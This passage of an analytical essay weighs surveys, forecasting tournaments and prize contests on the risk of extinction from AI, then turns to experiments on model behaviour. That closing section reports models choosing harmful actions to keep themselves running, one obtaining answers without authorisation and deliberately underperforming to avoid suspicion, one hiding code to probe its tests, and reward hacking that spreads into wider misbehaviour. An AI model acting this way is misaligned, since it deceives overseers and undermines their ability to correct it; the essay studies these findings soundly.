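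The median was 10% for the version about losing control and 5% for the other three. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered the two versions, so individual respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The survey is therefore not precise enough to support an argument that depends on the difference between 5% and 10%.

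Wording affected the answers about timing much more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap. The 50% date for tasks was 17 years away when respondents were asked to name the year, but 34 years away when they were given years and asked for probabilities.

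Some critics object to asking for a probability of extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and noted that some told respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part and complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

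Dietterich's point about assumptions is fair for some questions, but the general extinction question mentions only "future AI advances", without assuming that any particular system will exist. Van Erven is right that this question leaves out the mechanism, but a question meant to cover every route to extinction must leave it out, and respondents gave higher answers to the version that named one. Grace replies that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

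A closed question may also lead respondents with little practice in probability to write 5% for something they consider almost impossible, when 0.01% would be closer to their view. That could make the median too high. This explanation is less plausible for the large minority who gave 10% or more, because they passed over several smaller round numbers.

### Who answered and who did not

Grace and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and about 15% took part. Roughly half of those who answered put the risk at 5% or more. Among everyone invited, the share who hold that view could be anywhere from about 7.5%, if none of the nonrespondents share it, to 92.5%, if all of them do. The response rate alone can't narrow that range, because the true share depends on how closely the nonrespondents resemble the people who answered.

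Grace gives several reasons to think that the respondents closely resemble the researchers who were invited. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the survey team paid respondents so that people without strong views would have a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions mentioned extinction. However, women were about two-thirds as likely as average to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, though they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who had done their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall estimate.

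Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Members of the safety community may well have been more eager than others to take part, but the median would be the same without them.

That check does not rule out the opposite bias, in which sceptics like Dietterich do not take part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had a different reason for ignoring her invitation. She rarely answers strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people and people keen to be heard, and criticised it for leaving out conferences on AI ethics.

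Grace cites a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents, or about 8.5% of everyone invited, declined because of their opinions. If they would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the corrected median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile of responses, which Grace says is still 5%. Considerably more people would have to have declined because of their opinions to change the median, but a tiny poll is weak evidence that they didn't.

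Critics also object that AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace answers that funding for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder, and that she has written one of the better lists of arguments against expecting extinction. Funders' views seem more likely to influence which questions a survey includes than how thousands of strangers answer them.

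### An open question

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, used a different method and reached a very different conclusion. In June and July 2024, the University College London team emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. They think it is a mistake to ask researchers for predictions, because this treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how diverse and uncertain their views are. Instead, they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let respondents answer in their own words.

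The survey team, mainly Karanam, sorted the 3,718 answers by topic, allowing up to three topics per answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk. The team infers that AI researchers mostly see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not".

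The survey does not support such a broad answer. Its question measures what comes to mind first, which is useful for understanding the profession's priorities but does not measure how probable researchers think extinction is. A researcher who put the risk of extinction at 10% could still name misinformation as the greatest worry, because it is happening now and seems more tractable. Another might name extinction while thinking it very improbable.

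The 3.4% also depends on how the team defined its categories. It treated "alignment and control" (4.0% of answers) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) as separate topics. In one answer sorted under disempowerment, a respondent predicted the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems became more capable, which many writers would count as an existential risk. The three topics together cover at most 8.4% of answers, since one answer could fall under more than one topic. That is still a small minority, but it is about the same share as the most common single worries on the list.

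Non-response is at least as serious a problem in this survey as in the earlier one. The London team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses it analysed came from 4.3% of the people invited. The team offered no payment and ran the survey only in English.

The two surveys are compatible. More than half of Grace and colleagues' respondents thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 87% of the London team's respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks. A researcher could believe that AI will probably do more good than harm, that its most pressing dangers are ordinary ones, and that there is about a one in twenty chance that it ends very badly. The London team is right that a median hides the variety of opinion, but the probability survey also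 recorded that variety, with answers from 0% to 100%.

Tech Brew (2025) reported that researchers in the London survey who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks.

### People who chose the subject

Groups whose members have sought out the subject give much higher estimates. In February 2026, before a small summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 59 participants agreed to share their estimates publicly. A month later at Harvard, Nate Soares gave a short talk, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him on stage about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They polled the audience before and after the event, and 89 people answered both times. Kestin and Soares (2026) report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

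| Group | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | 89 | 50% | 50.5% |
| Harvard audience, after the event | 89 | 70% | 56.9% |

The questions differed slightly. The safety leaders estimated the risk before 2100, while the researchers' question set no end date. The Harvard audience had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which would normally raise an estimate. They also chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number, and the middle range was 40% to 60%, a natural choice for anyone unsure. The ranges also exaggerate the event's effect on the median, which moved up by a whole range although 61% of people did not change their answer and the mean rose by only about six points.

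Another question shows more clearly how unusual this audience was. Before the event, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Harvard's undergraduate association put the same statement to 273 students in 2024, about 40% agreed. Advances in AI between the two surveys may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend an event about AI killing everyone are also unlikely to be typical of a university or its neighbours.

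The Harvard figures do not suggest that understanding the arguments makes people either more or less worried. How much people had heard about the subject did not predict their estimates before the event, and the ten who called themselves experts gave initial estimates similar to those of the newcomers. In this audience, worry seems to have been more closely associated with the decision to attend than with knowledge. In Grace's survey, respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave the same median estimate as everyone else.

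Self-selection is even stronger among safety leaders, because someone who thinks the risk is one in a million is unlikely to spend a career on it. None of the 59 gave an estimate below 5%, the researchers' median. This self-selection does not show that they are wrong, since some may have joined the field because studying the risk convinced them it was high. Their opinion would then carry more weight than an outsider's. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish them from people who were worried first and studied the risk afterwards.

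Ordinary AI researchers are not neutral either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who thought AI was likely to destroy the world might well have chosen another profession. Kestin and Soares make a similar point about careers, but add that technical knowledge could raise estimates of the risk by making the difficulties clearer.

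Opinion among AI researchers varies with where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. The interviewers found ten of the 25 through personal networks and recommendations, and others through their published work on the subject. Interviews like these can help explain why researchers disagree, but they are a poor way to estimate how many hold each view.

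### Support for slowing down

In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). This suggests that unease reaches well beyond the safety community. But respondents might want a slowdown to protect jobs, elections or computer security, so the result does not show how likely they thought extinction was.

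Answers to questions about the pace of AI development also depend heavily on wording. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls of American adults from 2026, each worded differently. The share who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. If researchers' answers are nearly as sensitive to wording, a bare majority in one survey could be a minority or a large majority in another.

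Petitions are even weaker evidence of how common an opinion is. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, carries the names of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist. It warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and asks the American government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing development. The signatures do not show what share of employees agree, because those who did not sign may have disagreed or never seen the statement. Signatories also may not want a slowdown now, since the statement asks only for the means to slow development.

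### Counting one opinion many times

People can mistake repetition of published estimates for new evidence. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general extinction question, word for word, five times each. The median answer was 10%. Estimates from the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. Loss of control over AI was listed as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

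Kauk warns that the models' answers are not independent judgments, so they do not amount to 241 advisers agreeing that the risk is about 10%. The models learned from much of the same human writing, probably including the published surveys, and their developers then trained them further in how to respond. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations.

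A standard formula makes the problem precise. Suppose that *n* estimates each have an error with variance *σ*², and that the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the average error is then

*σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

If the errors are independent, their correlation *ρ* is 0, and averaging 241 estimates makes the typical error more than 15 times smaller. If *ρ* is 0.5, averaging reduces it by less than a third, and adding another thousand models would hardly help. A narrow spread of answers does not rule out a large error shared by all the models, because a shared error does not make their answers differ.

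One hint that the models may be doing more than repeating published estimates is that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the figure rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk leaves open whether any of this reflects an understanding of what AI can do, and suggests testing whether the answers persist when developers withhold published estimates from training.

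Other people's estimates can also influence survey answers. The 5% median made headlines in January 2024, and anyone who saw it may start from that number when asked for their own. Grace's team links to its earlier surveys in its invitations, although she says the linked pages do not draw attention to extinction. The median has been at least 5% in every round since 2016, which could reflect stable opinion or respondents anchoring on a figure they had already heard.

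### Researchers as judges of the risk

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. In 2023, solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was one of the few tasks that respondents thought AI was unlikely to be able to do within ten years. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years later. This is a reason for caution about any argument for safety that relies on researchers' long timelines, although one miss does not discredit the whole set of forecasts, and it concerns the speed of progress rather than its danger.

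Forecasting danger also requires judgement about politics, war and institutions, in which AI researchers have no special training. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analysed the risk carefully, and they were not asked to justify their numbers. People who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else, which is good evidence that enthusiasts did not distort the results, but also suggests that the typical answer depends little on having studied the subject.

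Grace claims only that the survey refutes the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. It does, and it also refutes the view that most researchers expect AI to destroy humanity. Given the spread of the 1,321 answers, the sampling error of the mean is only about 0.6 percentage points, so chance in who answered matters little. The mean could still be far too high or too low as an estimate of the risk itself, and surveying ten times as many people would not reveal the error. Finding out whose judgement deserves more weight requires forecasters with a record on questions whose answers are now known.

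## Forecasting studies and attempts to change minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It lasted from June to October and had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects. The organisers wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether people who forecast the next few years well agree about the coming century.

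### The 2022 tournament

It is hard to reward people for accurate forecasts about 2100, and nobody would be left to reward for correctly forecasting extinction. For questions that ran past 2030, the organisers therefore used *reciprocal scoring*. Each participant predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored best. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it directly rewards knowing what others believe. Participants could also win prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better.

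Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Catastrophe" here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
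| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. But people who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high probabilities for nuclear weapons and pandemics, so part of the gap may reflect a general tendency to expect disaster.

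When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the various risks, the superforecasters, like the other group, gave AI the largest share.

Some of the gap might come from different expectations about when AGI will arrive. When participants in a follow-up survey were told to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar takes this as evidence that the forecasts are sensitive to timing. However, the follow-up question was about "human extinction" and didn't name a cause. In the main tournament, superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, and experts across all fields had put it at 6%, the same as the follow-up figures. The apparent rise may therefore come largely from the change of question.

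The experts were also an unusual group. Readers of the institute's announcement pointed out that about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been those most interested in arguments about the end of the world.

The wording of the questions may also have affected both groups' estimates. When the institute put similar questions to members of the public, college graduates gave answers nearly a millionfold apart depending on how the question was put, a result Grace and colleagues cite as a warning. People who first saw examples of very unlikely events, expressed as odds, gave far lower estimates. One of the institute's employees thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, who were more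 used to probabilities or had already formed a view. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could account for the whole gap between 0.38% and 3%.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth on this measure, called reciprocal scoring, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though only five experts were in this group. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts this among its reasons for trusting superforecasters over experts. The reason is weak because, as Hadshar notes, superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers.

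Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion, even though money was offered for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely on distant questions because they would not soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The overestimate does look like bias, but the forecasts are weaker evidence, because anyone who sincerely expected the danger to come late would also forecast this way.

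Slow communication is another, more mundane explanation. Several participants later recalled that they had argued through written comments, often waited a week or more for a reply, and had forgotten the details by the time it came.

### Scoring the early questions

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and that both underestimated AI progress. The table, taken from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved on four tests.

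| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less surprised by all four results. Each result alone favours them by between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, and the combined evidence is probably closer to a single one of those ratios than to their product, because the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four results. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, would be correct only if the results were independent.

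Experts in other fields also expected faster change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. Both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that assumed current trends would continue.

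So early accuracy does not favour either side on the long-run question. The institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy so far and their estimates of the long-run risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* had also relied on scant earlier evidence that superforecasters have the better record, and the tie removes some of that support. The AI results suggest giving the experts somewhat more weight on how fast AI will improve. But they provide almost no evidence on whether capable systems will have dangerous goals or whether people will stop them, which is what the long-run disagreement is mostly about.

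More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. It used an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 "concerned" experts, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Open Philanthropy, which funds much AI safety research, funded the project. Its staff and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the participants read, forecast, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the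 median concerned participant spent 31.

They were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrow, covering only human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover would not count if a few billion people survived and the machines ran a thriving economy. The estimates therefore leave out much of what Carlsmith, for example, means by existential catastrophe.

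The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussion explained little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. The average for the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares polled shifted by about as much in one evening, but those people had not spent years defending a position.

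Such stubbornness may not be unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had joined similar projects in other fields, about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run a new experiment to test their rival theories, but nobody can run an experiment to settle whether AI will destroy humanity.

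Rosenberg and colleagues looked for other explanations of the gap. Misunderstanding was a poor one, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The researchers then asked whether the groups expected different things in the next few years. If so, there should be good cruxes, meaning questions that will be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk.

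A crux has to obey the rule that Carlsmith discusses, that today's estimate should equal the average of what a person expects it to be later. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the event in question, then

*P*(*U*) = *P*(*C*) × *P*(*U* | *C*) + *P*(not *C*) × *P*(*U* | not *C*)

The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates this with a concerned person whose estimate is 25%. That person gives an event a 20% chance, and would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not:

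0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The event would be very good news, but if it did not happen, that would have to be mildly bad news. In the matching example, a sceptic starts at 1% and considers a different event, also with a 20% chance. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if that event happened and fall to 0.41% if it did not.

These numbers make the question a fairly good crux by the project's standards. Learning the answer would remove about 5% of the concerned person's uncertainty, measured by entropy, and about 9% of the sceptic's, where 100% would mean knowing whether AI will cause the catastrophe. At least half of the participants in each group had a question about that informative.

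One of the best questions for narrowing the groups' disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if this happened, because they distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, and concerned participants would become less worried if it didn't. For the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

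A much better crux may not exist, because if both sides agreed on how likely an event was and on what it would show, they would already disagree less about the risk. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about alignment, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. Many familiar topics of debate, such as the economic effects of AI over the next few years, hardly mattered to either group. One question that mattered to both was whether their own peers would change their minds.

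The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. Both groups thought it very likely that AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking would exist by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned put it at 40%. But the groups expected very different paces of change. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

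The list of bad outcomes over a thousand years included the loss of half the population and very low human well-being, as well as extinction, so the forecasts don't show that the two groups agree about existential risk and differ only on the date. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, nearly twenty times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. So either the sceptics expected the danger to grow later, or most of their 30% was for outcomes that humanity would survive, and probably both are true.

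The remaining disagreement came from different starting points. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that long theoretical arguments help much with forecasting. Concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Neither starting point is foolish, and no event by 2030 was likely to make someone abandon theirs. Some sceptics rejected the idea that they were unconcerned, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

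### The expert panel of 2026

The institute now surveys a much larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The institute also puts the same questions to superforecasters and the public.

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work, the median is 10%.

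This estimate includes events far short of extinction. An event that just met the threshold would kill more than 800 million people and leave over seven billion alive. It would be the deadliest disaster in history, but humanity might recover completely. The question also excludes any loss of control in which few people die.

*Introducing LEAP* gives the average expert's probability as 28% for the slow-progress scenario and 23% for the rapid one. If the risk in the cases between them is 2% to 10%, the overall chance of such a catastrophe is roughly 4% to 8%. The calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average and uses answers from different surveys. Still, the result falls between the 2.13% that superforecasters gave and the 12% that AI experts gave on nearly the same question in 2022. Even the new panel's figure for rapid progress is below that 12%, which did not assume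 rapid progress. This suggests that the estimates depend heavily on which experts are asked.

Superforecasters are now more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. They give a median 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in the nine months to spring 2026 superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. Both groups give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median year is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. The two groups' old disagreement about the pace of AI has largely gone. Neither group persuaded the other, and both apparently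 changed their minds because of events.

### Prizes for a change of mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for published analysis that changed its views on AGI. The fund estimated a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or drastically curtail its potential through loss of control of AGI, assuming AGI arrived by 2070. It offered $500,000 for analysis that moved this estimate to 7% or 35%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. It offered similar prizes for changing its estimates of when AGI would arrive.

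The fund asked because it expected the answers to affect how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, thought others had not examined its assumptions enough. He described the 15% as fair betting odds, not a result from a tested model, and had drawn partly on Carlsmith's argument. Since the fund itself would judge whether an entry had changed its mind, it also planned a panel of superforecasters who could award smaller prizes if they thought the fund had wrongly refused to pay.

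The averaging rule that applies to cruxes also limited the chance of winning the upper prize. If 15% was a fair average of what the fund might come to believe, the chance that an argument would rightly raise the fund's estimate to 75% was at most one in five. A fall below 3% could have been much more likely.

FTX filed for bankruptcy before the entry deadline in December, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note saying that payment now seemed very unlikely. The large prizes therefore provide no evidence on whether a good argument could have changed the estimate.

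Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) called it the "spiritual successor" to the "now-defunct" earlier contest. It attracted 135 entries and paid $225,000 to six winners, listed in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023). All six challenged the funder's view from the sceptical side.

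Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared one of the two $50,000 first prizes for an argument from financial markets. People who expect to be either very rich or dead within a few decades have little reason to save, so real interest rates should have been high if investors expected transformative AI soon. Rates were not high. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly become far more capable while its good behaviour fails to keep up. David Wheaton put the default chance of deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' goals, below 1%. Zach Freitas-Groff used classes of comparable past events to estimate the risk, and Michael Cohen argued that systems trained to imitate people are probably safe. The sixth winner was Bates's paper on uncertainty.

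Readers criticized several of these. Some said that investors in 2023 had barely considered AGI, so interest rates contained no information about it. Ted Sanders, a commenter who had also entered the contest, replied that people with a lot of money at stake might be wrong, but their opinion was still some evidence. Critics of Bates's paper objected that the ordinary average of its probabilities was 9.7%, well above its headline figure, and that the paper treated the stages of a catastrophe as independent.

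Schukraft wrote that the contest's winning essays had not moved the judges' views "a ton", and that some entries had been rewarded for clearly stating a conclusion the judges rejected. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the 2022 tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to its view of AI. The tournament recorded what careful forecasters believed, but few of them changed anyone else's mind.

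### What would lower the estimates

Concerned participants in the 2023 project said they would worry less if nobody had found an AI able to copy itself and resist shutdown by 2030, because those abilities would have failed to appear despite years of progress. Experiments and incidents since then are directly relevant to whether AI has these abilities. Success in alignment research would presumably lower their estimates too, because many of their cruxes concerned it. Stronger government action might also lower them, since public attention had already changed some of their estimates.

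Sceptics mostly named things that would raise their estimates, such as AI systems harmfully seeking power. They would lower their estimates only slightly if those things did not happen, because they already expected them not to. In the institute's illustration, the sceptic's estimate falls from 1% to 0.41%.

None of these observations would take either side's estimate to zero. The concerned person's drop from 25% to 6.2% cuts the odds of catastrophe by a factor of five, but it would take ten independent pieces of evidence that strong to bring 25% down to one in ten million, the standard Price takes from aviation. The institute acknowledges that real cruxes are not independent. If AI fails one test of dangerous ability, it is likely to fail the others, so each further result would change the estimate less. The sceptics' actual median of 0.12% is still 12,000 times Price's standard. The best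 cruxes also concern what people will have seen by 2030, whereas the estimates cover every system that anyone might build before 2100.

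## Experiments on AI models

Several of the forecasters' cruxes concern how AI models behave, and researchers can already test some of that behavior. Their experiments provide direct evidence on premise 2 of the argument for existential risk, that developers cannot reliably give a system the goals they intend. They also provide evidence on premise 3, because they can show whether a model will break rules or resist shutdown to reach a goal. They provide almost no evidence on premise 4, because researchers cannot stage a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence.

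Unintended goals appear even in very simple systems. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Both goals led to the same behaviour during training, so nobody could have noticed the difference. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this kind of error systematically, with more than 100 training sequences and more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Training can therefore produce the wrong goal, but it remains an open question how often this happens in capable language models and whether the resulting goals are dangerous.

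### Staged scenarios

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests that put leading AI models under pressure in simulated companies. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that models under enough pressure chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or to keep themselves running. Anthropic calls this "agentic misalignment". This gives premise 3 some support, since the models behaved much as Russell's coffee-fetching robot would.

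The usual objection is that such scenarios are contrived. The testers decide what threatens the model and which harmful options it has. Language models are also trained on a great deal of fiction about machines that turn on their owners, so a model in such a scenario may be continuing a familiar story. The objection is right about frequency, because a test designed to provoke bad behaviour cannot show how often a model would behave badly in an ordinary office. Its results should not be read as estimates of risk.

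The possibility that a model is only role-playing is less convincing as a reason to ignore the tests, because a model with access to a company's email can do the same damage whether it is playing a villain or has harmful goals of its own. Models also misbehave without a dramatic scenario. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects several examples. One of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests it had to pass.

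An artificial scenario can also make a model look better than it is. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that faced a conflict between its grader and its users, recognised it as a test, and sided with the users because it reasoned that graders would reward that. Anthropic's own audits have had the same problem. After its models misbehaved in real incidents, the company acknowledged that its pre-release testing had not warned it of misalignment that severe.

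### Cheating that spreads

Modern language models learn many of their skills by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, for example by editing the tests that check its code. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's real training process went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, followed this up in March 2026 with *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, whose title suggests a partial confirmation.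 Other researchers have found similar effects after training models to write insecure code or to cheat on harmless tasks such as writing poetry.

This makes premise 2 more likely, because a small fault in a grader can apparently change much more than the behaviour it rewards. Developers who leave a loophole in a coding exercise would expect the model to exploit only such loopholes, which is a much smaller problem.

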